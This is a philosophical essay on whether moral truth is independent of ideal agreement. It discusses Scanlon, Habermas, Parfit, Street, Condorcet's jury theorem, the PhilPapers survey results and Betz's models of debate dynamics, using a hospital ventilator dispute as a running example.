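In 1738 the Quakers of Philadelphia disowned Benjamin Lay, who had published a book calling slave-keeping Quakers apostates and had disrupted their meetings for years. About forty years later the same body forbade its members to own slaves. A few Quakers had protested before Lay, but he was nearly alone in his own meeting, and he was right. Realists can say that he recognized a moral truth that most people around him did not.

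Constructivists, who think that moral truths result from a suitable procedure of reasoning, can also say he was right. An ideal discussion would have given enslaved people a say, so it would have supported his view, even though hardly anyone actually shared it.

To find a case that divides the two views, the realist has to imagine a dissenter who remains alone under ideal conditions. Everybody has heard her, nobody has threatened or misled anyone, and everyone else still thinks she is wrong. The realist says she could be right. The constructivist will ask what she has noticed that the others have not. If she can give them a good reason, people arguing under ideal conditions should recognize it, and if she can't, it isn't clear why anybody should believe her.

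The realist can answer that a person may be right without being able to show it. But then the example persuades only those who already think there is a moral truth for her to be right about. In all the historical cases that make the lone dissenter so appealing, like Lay's, other people later came to agree.

The imagined case does show something about meaning. A person can understand the question "Everyone would accept this under ideal conditions, but is it right?" and sincerely wonder about the answer. In 1903, G. E. Moore used questions like this to argue against defining "good" in terms of natural properties such as pleasure. He thought that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be like asking whether a triangle has three sides.

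The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that rightness could turn out to be ideal agreement even though "right" does not mean "ideally agreed". Similarly, water is H₂O, but people could once sensibly wonder whether it was, because the meanings of the words do not settle the question. The dissenter therefore refutes only a constructivist who offers a definition of "right". The realist needs an argument about explanation to refute a constructivist who offers a theory of what rightness consists in.

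### The Euthyphro argument

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an argument for a moral truth that agreement does not create. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over a labourer's death and is sure that this is the pious thing to do. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro eventually says that it is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, and Socrates points out that the gods' love cannot then be what makes anything pious.

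Realists replace the gods with ideal debaters and use the same argument about wrongness:

1. Ideal debaters would agree to condemn torture for fun because it is wrong.
2. Suppose that their agreement is what makes it wrong. Torture is then wrong because they would agree to condemn it.
3. Put together, these claims mean that they would agree because torture is wrong, and that it is wrong because they would agree. Each fact is supposed to explain the other, so neither has been explained.
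4. If the first claim is true, the supposition in the second must therefore be false. Their agreement does not make torture wrong.

The argument is compatible with ideal debaters condemning all wrong acts and no others. It is an objection only to the claim that their condemnation explains why those acts are wrong. Similarly, gods who know everything about piety would love all pious things and nothing else, but their love would not make those things pious.

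A defender of agreement can reject the first claim. The debaters could condemn torture because it causes terrible pain for no good purpose, not because they detect its wrongness. The pain would then explain the agreement, and the agreement would make torture wrong, so the explanation would not be circular. Habermas's universalization principle (U) fits this pattern, because under it people consider how a norm affects their interests, not whether it is already right.

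But this invites the simpler objection that if the pain is enough to convince everyone that people must not torture, it seems enough to make torture wrong, and the agreement adds nothing. Philosophers call this the redundancy objection and have debated it mostly in connection with one theory.

T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1998 that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He named this theory "contractualism", a choice he regrets in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025). Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) had considered an earlier version. She was willing to grant that the principle might be a necessary truth, so that it would never misclassify an act. But she could not believe that what makes it wrong to torture babies to death for fun is that a system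 of rules nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it.

*Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* argues that the objection rests on a false assumption, that Scanlon meant to say what makes acts wrong. In a passage Meneghello quotes, Scanlon wrote that his account also seeks to "characterize wrongness in a way that makes clear what reasons wrongness provides". On this reading, the pain makes torture wrong, and its wrongness consists in our being unable to justify it to others.

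Parfit thought this reply made the theory trivial. If "wrong" means "disallowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula means only that acts disallowed by those principles are disallowed by them. Parfit wanted Scanlon to say that being disallowed in this way *makes* an act wrong in some further sense. This claim would be informative, but it is the one Thomson couldn't believe.

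Scanlon's test looks more useful when an act's obvious features do not settle whether it is wrong. Suppose a doctor promises to phone a patient's daughter before making any decision, but another patient collapses as the doctor reaches for the telephone. Breaking a promise is usually wrong, but not always. Scanlon would compare principles. The collapsing patient could reasonably reject a principle that required doctors to keep every promise. The daughter could reasonably reject one that let doctors break a promise whenever somebody else would gain more, because a doctor's assurance would then be worthless. An acceptable principle would excuse the doctor in some emergencies but not in others. Comparing principles explains the difference between those emergencies, which the fact that she broke a promise cannot explain. Torture for fun makes the test look redundant because nobody has to compare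 principles to see that it is wrong.

Critics also accused Scanlon of circularity, because "reasonable" sounds like a moral word. Adams (2001) noted that Scanlon had called it an idea with moral content. Scanlon now says that the word means only what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. The considerations in his test are personal ones, such as the years of life someone would lose under a principle, and we can judge whether they are sufficient without first judging what is right or wrong.

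Scanlon concedes that he can't always keep morality out. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is in severe pain, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are watching. Nearly everyone thinks they should interrupt it. To get that answer, Scanlon has to say that the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to the decision, however many of them there are, and he grants that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question". He thinks his own theory can settle what is relevant when the station has promised people an uninterrupted match, but he is less sure that it can in general.

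Scanlon makes the more important concession when he explains why he regrets the name "contractualism". He says morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, not on an actual or hypothetical agreement. Ideal debaters would reject a principle because they have sufficient reason to, and they would have that reason whether or not they agreed. This answers the Euthyphro argument about wrongness by accepting its point that reasons don't depend on agreement. He thinks Habermas's theory also ultimately depends on similar claims about reasons.

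Habermas could repeat that only agreement settles how much A's place in the queue should count against B's greater chance of living. The realist can then ask how the debaters choose the weights. If they have good reasons for their choice, those reasons existed before the agreement. If they have none, they could just as well have chosen other weights, and it is hard to see why the result should bind anyone.

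A position between these two is that reasons may rule out most answers but leave several, and people may then have to settle on one. Scanlon describes privacy this way. Everyone has reason to want some protection from being watched, but societies can draw the boundaries differently. Once a reasonable practice exists, violating it is wrong, even though the same act might have been permissible under another practice. An actual agreement, rather than an ideal one, helps make the act wrong here, and it binds people only because they already had reason to want some practice of this kind.

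Scanlon challenges realists with a case of Parfit's. Grey could give White an organ, which would cost Grey a few years of life and give White many more. Most people think Grey may keep his organ. Scanlon asks why, if this is simply a moral fact, White should accept it as a justification for letting him die sooner. Scanlon can at least tell White that under a rule letting people demand organs, someone with a greater need could take the new organ from him too. A realist might reply that Grey's right to his own body needs no further justification. Scanlon admits that this right seems clearer than the balance of reasons meant to explain it, which counts in the realist's favour.

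### Democratic debate as a way of finding the answer

If a moral question has a correct answer, people have a reason to value a debate for tending to find that answer, and not only for being fair. Some political philosophers have defended democracy on this ground. In *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Schwartzberg (2015) traces the idea to work in the 1980s by Joshua Cohen and others, who were responding to the political scientist William Riker.

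Riker had used results about voting to argue that "the will of the people" often has no definite content. Suppose three committee members rank the rules for allocating ventilators like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Queue | Survival | Lottery |
| Ben | Survival | Lottery | Queue |
| Clara | Lottery | Queue | Survival |

Two of the three prefer the queue to the survival ranking, two prefer the survival ranking to the lottery, and two prefer the lottery to the queue. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

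Cohen answered that votes can express judgments instead of preferences. In his "epistemic conception" of 1986, the correct answer does not depend on the vote, and voters say what they believe it is and revise their beliefs when they learn what others think. The committee could still produce the same cycle, but the cycle would then show that some members were mistaken about the right rule, not that there was no right rule.

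In Cohen's theory, as *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) describes it, an answer is right, roughly, because ideal democratic agents would agree on it. Actual democratic debate might be good at finding the right answer because it resembles the ideal debate that defines it.

That resemblance is weaker support than it looks, because a debate can meet most of the ideal conditions without coming close to the answer they would produce. For example, if consultants dominate a hospital's committee, giving B's sister twice as much speaking time departs further from the rule of equal chances but might bring the result closer to what everyone would accept under ideal conditions.

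David Estlund has a different view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. He starts from the thought that people must want more from democracy than fairness, because tossing a coin is also fair. But if correct answers matter, it seems that the people who know most should rule. Estlund raises this worry in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, along with doubts about whether political questions have correct answers and whether ordinary voters could find them. Trejo Mathys uses Estlund's term "epistocracy" for rule by those who know better, and treats it as a challenge that both Estlund and Habermas must meet.

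Estlund answers that knowing better does not by itself give a person authority over others. People could reasonably reject any list of experts, since it might carry biases that nobody has yet identified. He therefore asks only that democratic procedures do better than chance, and better than any other arrangement that no one could reasonably reject. A law can then bind people even when it is mistaken, much as a court's verdict does if that kind of trial usually gets things right.

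Estlund's view suits the lone dissenter better than Rousseau's theory of democracy does. Rousseau thought a citizen who lost a vote should conclude that he had been mistaken about the general will. Estlund lets the dissenter obey the law and still believe the majority got it wrong. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* objects that his view still gives too much weight to correctness, and so cannot explain how differences in people's outlooks might be productive.

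### Condorcet's eleven judges

The mathematical case for trusting a majority comes from a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that judges choose between two options by majority vote. In the simplest version, the judges are equally reliable and their votes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely.

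Suppose that eleven judges decide whether a rule is just, and each has a probability *p* of being right. A correct majority needs at least six correct votes, so its probability is

P = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges out of eleven.

| Judges who are right | Ways this can happen | Probability if *p* = 60% | Probability if *p* = 40% |
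|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 462 | 22.07% | 14.71% |
| 7 | 330 | 23.65% | 7.01% |
| 8 | 165 | 17.74% | 2.34% |
| 9 | 55 | 8.87% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 11 | 2.66% | 0.07% |
| 11 | 1 | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Correct majority | | 75.35% | 24.65% |

If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 judges this rises to about 98%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right less than 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. So when a shared prejudice makes people wrong more often than right, a larger assembly is more likely to get the answer wrong.

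The assumption of independence rarely holds. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and blame the assumption for the misleading conclusion that huge crowds cannot err. The members of a hospital committee all read the same scores, so if the scores are misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good, which it is in 80% of cases, and 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. Yet eleven judges reach a correct majority only about 74% of the time, and adding more never raises that figure above 80%, because the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong when the evidence misleads.

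Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem are hard to satisfy together. Among cases with misleading evidence, the judges' errors may be independent, but the judges are no longer better than chance, while across all cases they are better than chance but their errors are not independent. Under their 2012 theorem, large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups. That theorem also gives discussion and education a purpose that Condorcet's version lacks, since both can reduce how often the evidence misleads everyone.

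Realists and their opponents can both use Condorcet's theorem. It assumes a correct answer that the judges can get right or wrong, but the calculation works for any answer that their votes do not determine. That answer could be a stance-independent truth about justice or whatever everyone would accept under ideal conditions. In the second case, a 60% reliable judge is one who correctly identifies the ideal agreement 60% of the time, and all the numbers in the table stay the same. The theorem would be uninformative only if the actual vote *defined* the right answer, because every majority would then be right automatically.

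The two standards lead to different explanations of why a judge might do better than chance. A defender of ideal agreement can say that the judge knows what people want and which objections they are likely to raise. A realist has to explain how the judge could detect a truth that doesn't depend on what people would accept.

### Knowing facts that cause nothing

Enoch and Parfit accept that moral facts do not cause anything. These facts do not act on people the way acid acts on litmus paper to turn it red, so it is hard to see how an argument could lead people towards them.

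Some realists hold that moral facts have effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Sturgeon argues that Hitler's moral depravity explains what he did, and that he would have acted differently if he had not been depraved. A critic can say that Hitler's hatred and ambition explain his actions, whether or not those traits were depraved. Sturgeon's argument is available mainly to realists who think that depravity consists in natural facts such as Hitler's hatred and ambition.

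Parfit preferred a comparison with mathematics. Numbers do not cause anything either, but people can know that there is no largest prime because they can prove it. Moral arguments sometimes work similarly. Thomson describes how people try to settle a moral dispute by looking for something in each other's beliefs that bears on it. A man may believe that black people are human beings and that all human beings have certain rights, but avoid concluding that his discrimination against black people is wrong. An opponent can point out that his beliefs already commit him to this conclusion. Nobody has to observe a moral fact, and Thomson thinks much moral progress happens this way.

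Thomson also admits that this method has limits. The opponent has shown that the man's beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them is false, so he could restore consistency by giving up his belief in human rights. She thinks that some disputes, perhaps including the one about capital punishment, might end in a stalemate in which neither side has made a factual mistake or failed to draw a conclusion. In her view, this would not discredit moral argument in general, because some moral judgments could not have been false and others follow from them.

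Everything then depends on where people start. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good reason to trust those starting points. Evolution has greatly influenced what people value. People tend to think that they should protect their children and return favours, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. Street asks how that influence relates to the independent moral truth that realists believe in.

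The realist might say that evolution's influence on our moral judgments has no relation to moral truth. In that case, Street argues, trusting those judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We might arrive, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Further argument won't correct our judgments, because we can test a moral judgment only against other judgments, which evolution has influenced too.

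Alternatively, the realist might say that natural selection favoured people who could recognize moral truths. Street considers this bad science. Parents who felt strongly that they ought to feed their children would have had more surviving children whether or not the feeling was accurate. This explains the belief without relying on moral truth, and it is simpler than the realist's explanation.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Most realists have tried to do without such tracking. Enoch suggests that survival, or at least what helps creatures survive, is generally good. If so, many of the beliefs that evolution favoured because they promote survival are roughly true, even though selection never responded to their truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy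 describes a version of this argument in which cooperation and social bonds are among the things that have independent value.

The obvious objection is that Enoch uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs. If evolution gave us the belief that survival is good, we can't use that belief to show that evolution led us in the right direction. Enoch could reply that people also have to use their senses to check their eyesight. But they can compare what they see with what they touch, and they have no comparable second source for moral beliefs.

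Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the complaint by considering two possibilities. If pain is usually bad, evolution has given people many accurate beliefs by making them hate pain. If it isn't, most of what people believe about pain is mistaken, and a realist can accept this. Skarsaune concludes that evolution adds nothing to the realist's existing difficulties in either case. This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't show whether pain is usually bad, and a person deciding whether to trust moral argument needs to know that.

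Other replies claim that Street's argument would prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Katia Vavova and Justin Clarke-Doane for the point that evolution also shaped the abilities people use in abstract physics and mathematics, yet few people conclude that beliefs in those fields are unjustified. But physicists can test their theories by experiment, so the comparison works better for pure mathematics. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) argues that if evolution undermines independent reasons for action, it should also undermine independent reasons for belief. Most people find it much harder to accept that what they have reason to believe depends on their own attitudes. Street has since been willing to accept this, but anyone who isn't must find a difference between the two kinds of reason or give up her argument.

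The evolutionary challenge also affects Scanlon, because he treats facts about reasons as basic and has to explain how people know them. It is much less threatening to those who think morality comes from people's own attitudes. Street argues that antirealists can accept everything biologists say about how those attitudes arose, since antirealists don't believe in an independent truth that evolution could have led people away from.

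Charles Darwin remarked in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist can say that they would be wrong. Someone who bases morality on attitudes has to say, uncomfortably, that this depends on what such creatures would value after reflection. Habermas's universalization principle (U) would require the brothers to accept the rule too, and most would presumably object. But brothers who grew up that way might sincerely accept their own deaths, and then U would not rule out the killing.

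## How ideal must the debaters be, and would they agree?

A defender of ideal agreement could say that brothers who accept their own deaths are not ideal debaters, because anyone who thought clearly about such a rule would reject it. But it is hard to say what thinking clearly requires. If the brothers only need to know more facts and avoid contradicting themselves, they may still accept the rule. If they also need to see that their lives matter, the defender has included a moral judgment in the description of an ideal debater, and the brothers' agreement only repeats that judgment.

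Idealizing the debaters creates a dilemma. If a philosopher describes them without moral terms, as informed, consistent and equal, they might agree on something monstrous or never agree. If the philosopher also makes them wise and fair, they will give better answers, but nobody can pick out the fair debaters without already knowing something about fairness, so fairness can't consist in their agreement.

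### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right, roughly, if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, including how each person feels. She has no stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved. She is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth deliberately left moral facts out of her knowledge, because an observer who already knew which acts were right would approve of those acts, and the definition would be circular.

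Suppose she considers the ventilator. She knows exactly how likely A and B are to survive, and she can feel what it would be like to be either of them. She favours neither, but Firth's list includes no rule for combining what she feels on behalf of each. If she adds up everybody's gains and losses as though they were her own, she will choose the rule that does the most good in total. Rawls pointed out in *A Theory of Justice* that an impartial observer who sympathizes in this way ends up a utilitarian. If she considers each person's complaint separately, she might prefer a lottery. Both ways of judging are impartial, and Firth would need a moral reason to require one of them.

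Firth wanted the observer to be otherwise normal because someone who knew everything and felt nothing might watch torture with indifference. However, Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have all the qualities on Firth's list and still react differently because they had grown up in different societies. Under Firth's definition, which refers to *any* ideal observer, an act that one would approve of and another would condemn is neither right nor wrong.

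Firth's best reply is that he drew the list from how people already criticize moral judgments. They tell each other "You wouldn't think that if you knew what it was like" or "You're only saying that because he's your brother", and they can recognize these as good criticisms without a moral theory. The qualities on the list correct familiar mistakes without deciding the moral answers in advance. I find this convincing for knowledge and imagination. It is less convincing for impartiality, because many people think a daughter *should* care more about her father than about the man in the next bed, and they wouldn't call that a mistake.

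### Smith's fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith based morality on reasons for action. He argued that a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual situation. Smith avoids the conditional fallacy because the rational version gives her advice rather than an example to copy. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires fit together. For example, someone who wants to help her neighbours and her colleagues might notice that she wants to help people in general, and come to care about strangers too.

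Smith also held that reasons are the same for everyone in the same situation. This requires all fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in that situation, whatever they wanted to begin with. He accepted that if their desires would still differ, there are no moral facts.

The standard problem case is Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows every fact, including how torture feels, and uses this knowledge to choose his methods. His desires fit together perfectly. If he counts as fully rational, then fully rational people do not all want the same things, and on Smith's theory nobody has a moral reason to refrain from torture.

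Smith could reply that Caligula's desires are arbitrary and that further reflection would remove them. But the desire to cause as much suffering as possible is as simple and general as the desire to prevent as much suffering as possible, so if the second is more rational, that cannot be because it is better organized. Street, who thinks that reasons depend on a person's own values, accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, but adds that a creature like him would be very unlike any human being we know.

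In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his 1994 book's answer to whether reason can criticize what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In papers from the 2010s he had argued that every agent needs the ability to form true beliefs and to act on its desires, so an ideal agent would want to protect these abilities and not interfere with them, in itself and in others. Caligula would then fall short as an agent, and Smith could exclude him without calling him wicked. It is easy to see why an agent would protect its own abilities, but Smith needs another argument for why it must also protect its victim's, and it is hard to find one that doesn't assume that other people matter.

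Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, disputes a comparison behind theories of this type. On one view, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in daylight, and some philosophers think an act is similarly desirable because ideal people would desire it. Jaffro answers that seeing red is a response to something in the tomato that causes it, but people do not respond to what seems morally desirable in that sense. If he is right, philosophers cannot specify good conditions for moral judgment the way they specify daylight for seeing colours.

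### Habermas's participants

Habermas specifies how people should argue and lets them learn from each other, so he does not need to describe wise people. The debaters may start out ignorant and selfish. Anyone who would suffer under a rule is there to object to it, so a sadist would have to persuade his victims. This is Habermas's best reply to the dilemma, and it makes a monstrous agreement much less likely than if one observer decided alone.

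But some people sincerely agree to get less than others. An old man on the hospital's committee says that young patients should always get the ventilator first, because he has had his turn. He might be generous and wise, or he might have spent his life among people who treated him as if he didn't matter. Habermas can say that the old man's consent isn't free if it depends on false beliefs that discussion would correct. This reply covers many cases, since people often defend an unequal rule by making false claims about those it harms. But the old man may have all his facts right. To decide whether he is generous or has too low an opinion of himself, the rest of the committee needs some idea of what he is owed.

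Caligula is a problem here too, because a rule against torture affects him and he refuses to accept it. Habermas has to discount his refusal, presumably because others could not share his reason for it. Yet a whole crowd at a Roman arena could share it. The real objection to the crowd is that it ignores the interests of the person in the arena, and that objection relies on a moral demand to weigh everyone's interests equally. Habermas tried to derive that demand from the rules of argument, but hardly anyone thinks he succeeded.

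He could instead openly assume, as Benhabib does, that everyone deserves equal respect. The theory would then not explain why people matter equally, but it could still show what follows if they do. This is less ambitious, but it seems to me the most a defender of ideal agreement can reasonably claim. It also leaves the problem that people who respect each other equally may disagree.

### Would fair and well-informed people agree?

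In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. He was a realist, so he did not think this agreement would make their beliefs true. But he thought that people recognize moral truths by reflecting on them, and it would be hard to believe in this ability if ideal thinkers still disagreed deeply.

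According to Parfit, many moral disagreements have causes that would be absent under ideal conditions. People have interests at stake, disagree about the facts, or rely on different religious beliefs. Other disputes are about matters of degree, such as how much rich people should give to poor ones. Parfit also argued that rival moral theories are closer than they look. In his view, the same acts are wrong according to the best versions of Kant's ethics, Scanlon's theory, and rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules that would make things go best. He compared the defenders of these theories to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

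The theories might well converge in the ventilator case. A rule consequentialist would favour the rule that saves the most lives over the years, and Scanlon's test might support the same rule if that rule used a lottery for close cases. But Parfit made the theories converge by revising them. A doctor who believes it is always wrong to take a ventilator from a patient who is using it, however many others that would save, may see no reason to accept the revision.

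Smith was optimistic in 1994 because he thought moral argument had already brought people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery. He thought remaining disagreements often persist because some people haven't thought the matter through or are deferring to an authority. The past agreement is evidence for his view, but conquest, trade and compulsory schooling also make people's opinions more alike. To support Smith, a historian would have to show that the arguments changed people's minds.

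J. L. Mackie drew the opposite conclusion from history. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that moral codes differ because people live differently. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. He thought scientists disagree because they have to guess from inadequate evidence, and he doubted that most moral disagreements arise that way. If ways of life cause moral disagreements, more information might not resolve them.

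One reply is that people in different circumstances may be applying the same principle. Desert nomads may leave a dying man behind, though they care about him as much as hospital staff would, because carrying him would kill the others. Mackie allowed that this explains some differences in moral judgment, but he thought people usually judge an act by their immediate reaction to it rather than from a principle that others might share.

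Rawls gave a different explanation of why people who reason well and in good faith disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed several causes, which he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence is often complicated and conflicting, and moral concepts are vague. Even people who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because their life experiences differ. The considerations on each side may be of different kinds and hard to compare, and no society has room for every value.

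Full information would deal with the conflicting evidence. Firth's observer, who can imagine every life from the inside, might also overcome the limits of having lived only one. But neither her information nor her imagination settles how she should weigh A's place in the queue against B's better chance of living. Rawls meant his list to explain why citizens should tolerate each other, and he took no position on whether there is a moral truth behind their disagreements.

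The burdens of judgment affect some questions more than others. Nearly everyone can condemn torture for fun without weighing competing reasons, because there is almost nothing to say for it, while people who discuss ventilators have to compare serious reasons on each side. Parfit's prediction is therefore much more plausible for gross cruelty than for the hospital's rule, although questions like the hospital's are the ones people need to debate.

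### If they never agree

Suppose the committee argues under ideal conditions for as long as anybody likes, and half still favour the queue while the other half favour the survival ranking. Someone who believes moral truth is independent of agreement would see this as ignorance. If only one rule is just, half the committee is wrong and will stay wrong, even though nobody has made a mistake that the others could point out.

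On Peirce's account, there is no true answer, because neither opinion would survive inquiry. Habermas would have to say that neither rule is valid. The hospital still has to do something with the ventilator, and leaving it unused is also a policy that both patients could reject. A fair compromise would settle what to do without making either rule right.

The committee might agree that both rules are permissible, but not if a member thinks that the survival ranking is unjust to people with chronic illnesses. She doesn't regard that ranking as acceptable, so she also disagrees with the claim that both rules are permissible. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is different, because people who prefer one side can see that the other would work as well.

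A defender of agreement could define an act as permissible unless ideal debaters would unanimously forbid it. Then one debater with coherent but cruel values, such as a Caligula, could make torture permissible by refusing to forbid it. To prevent this, the theory has to exclude him for being cruel or unreasonable, which brings back the dilemma of idealization. Someone who believes in independent truth can also hold that some questions have several right answers, but she doesn't infer this from people's disagreement.

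### How philosophers actually divide

Professional philosophers are not ideal debaters, but they have more time and training for moral argument than most people. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked philosophers for their views on 100 questions. One question was about normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. Respondents could choose more than one theory. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,741 philosophers who answered:

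| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Choose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: some acts are wrong even if they have the best results | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism: what is right depends on results | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics: morality starts from what a good person is like | 36.99% | 25.04% |

About 34% gave some other answer. If the three theories compete, which Parfit would deny, and at most one of them is true, then at least 41% of these philosophers lean towards a single theory that is false.

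The respondents agreed more about particular cases. On whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, 63% were in favour and 13% against. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a bridge, 22% were in favour and 56% against. About 82% considered first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. They were much more divided over food. 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, 26% accepted only vegetarian food, and 18% only vegan food.

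The survey shows that years of training and argument have not produced agreement on a moral theory, but not whether ideal debaters would agree. Most respondents came from North America, Europe and Australasia, as Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* notes, so even their agreement on abortion could reflect a similar background. Bourget and Chalmers, quoted in the same piece, say that philosophers often appeal to how common a view is when deciding which views to take seriously, and that a survey lets them get the numbers right. That is a more modest use than treating the majority view as probably true.

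The same philosophers were less divided about whether there is moral truth at all. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Some of the 62% may not believe in independent truth, since "realism" has weaker senses. In a smaller group given a more detailed question with five options, 21% accepted or leaned towards constructivism.

### A debate in three sentences

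Unlike a survey, a computer simulation can separate the effect of argument from other influences on people's opinions, although only for very simple debaters. In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used simulations to investigate whether argument helps opponents overcome disagreement and whether it brings them closer to the truth. He treated these as separate questions, in different parts of the book.

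The simulations use his theory of dialectical structures, which Kopecky (2025) explains and develops in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*. A debate starts with a stock of sentences and their negations. An argument has some of these sentences as premises and another as its conclusion, which the premises together imply. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and defeats it if its conclusion negates one of those premises. A dialectical structure is a set of arguments and the relations of support and defeat between them.

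Each debater has a position, which marks sentences as true or false. A complete position marks every sentence in the debate. In the model, debaters always accept that an argument is valid, so they can't hold that its premises are all true and its conclusion is false, though they can reject a premise. A position is coherent if it follows this rule for every argument in the debate.

Consider three sentences about the ventilator:

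- *p*: B is more likely than A to survive with the ventilator.
- *q*: When two patients need the same ventilator, the hospital must give it to the one more likely to survive with it.
- *r*: The hospital must give this ventilator to B.

Three sentences, *p*, *q* and *r*, can each be true or false, so there are eight complete positions. If somebody argues that *p* and *q* are true, and therefore *r* is too, the argument excludes only the position that accepts *p* and *q* but rejects *r*. People can still hold any of the other seven, including the one that rejects all three.

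Betz measured how far the arguments in a debate have narrowed people's options. *Inferential density*, a page in the manual for Kopecky's simulation software, gives the formula:

D = (*n* − log₂ *m*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *m* the number of coherent, complete positions. Density is 0 before anyone has argued, and 1 when only one position is left. With three sentences and seven positions, it is about 0.06. Kopecky's debates have up to 20 sentences, and 20 sentences allow 1,048,576 complete positions. An argument with two premises excludes an eighth of these but raises the density only to about 0.01. A single good argument therefore leaves people free to hold most of the positions.

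### Agreement and truth measured separately

Agreement between two debaters is the share of sentences on which they give the same answer, so if they match on two sentences out of three, their agreement is 2/3. Betz measured agreement in a group by averaging over all pairs. To measure closeness to the truth in the same way, the researcher has to mark one position as true and compare each debater's answers with it.

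Suppose the queue is the just rule, so that *p* is true and *q* and *r* are false. A surgeon accepts all three sentences. A nurse accepts *p* and *q* but thinks A should have the ventilator, so she rejects *r*. When the surgeon presents his argument from *p* and *q* to *r*, the nurse has to change her mind about something. Debaters in these models keep as many of their old beliefs as they can, but she can restore coherence in three ways that each change only one belief.

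| What the nurse does | Agreement with the surgeon | Average share of true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She accepts *r*: B must have the ventilator | 1 | 1/3 |
| She rejects *q*, the rule about survival | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She rejects *p*, the claim about B's chances | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If she accepts *r*, the two of them agree completely but are further from the truth on average, whereas if she rejects *q*, they agree less but are closer to it. The two responses are equally rational in the model. The argument shows that her beliefs conflict but not which one she should give up. Thomson made the same point about the man who believed in human rights and discriminated against black people.

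Betz's subtitle, *How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*, is optimistic, and a simple calculation shows how argument can help on average even though it may do harm in a particular case. Suppose that one of the eight positions is true, that arguments exclude false positions at random, and that two debaters independently pick any of the *m* positions still available, with equal probability. The chance that they pick different ones is (*m* − 1)/*m*, and two different positions disagree on average about 4/7 of the sentences. The average agreement is therefore

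1 − (4/7) × (*m* − 1)/*m*

Comparing one debater's position with the true one gives the same formula for the average share of true beliefs.

| Positions left | Density | Average agreement | Average share of true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 6% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

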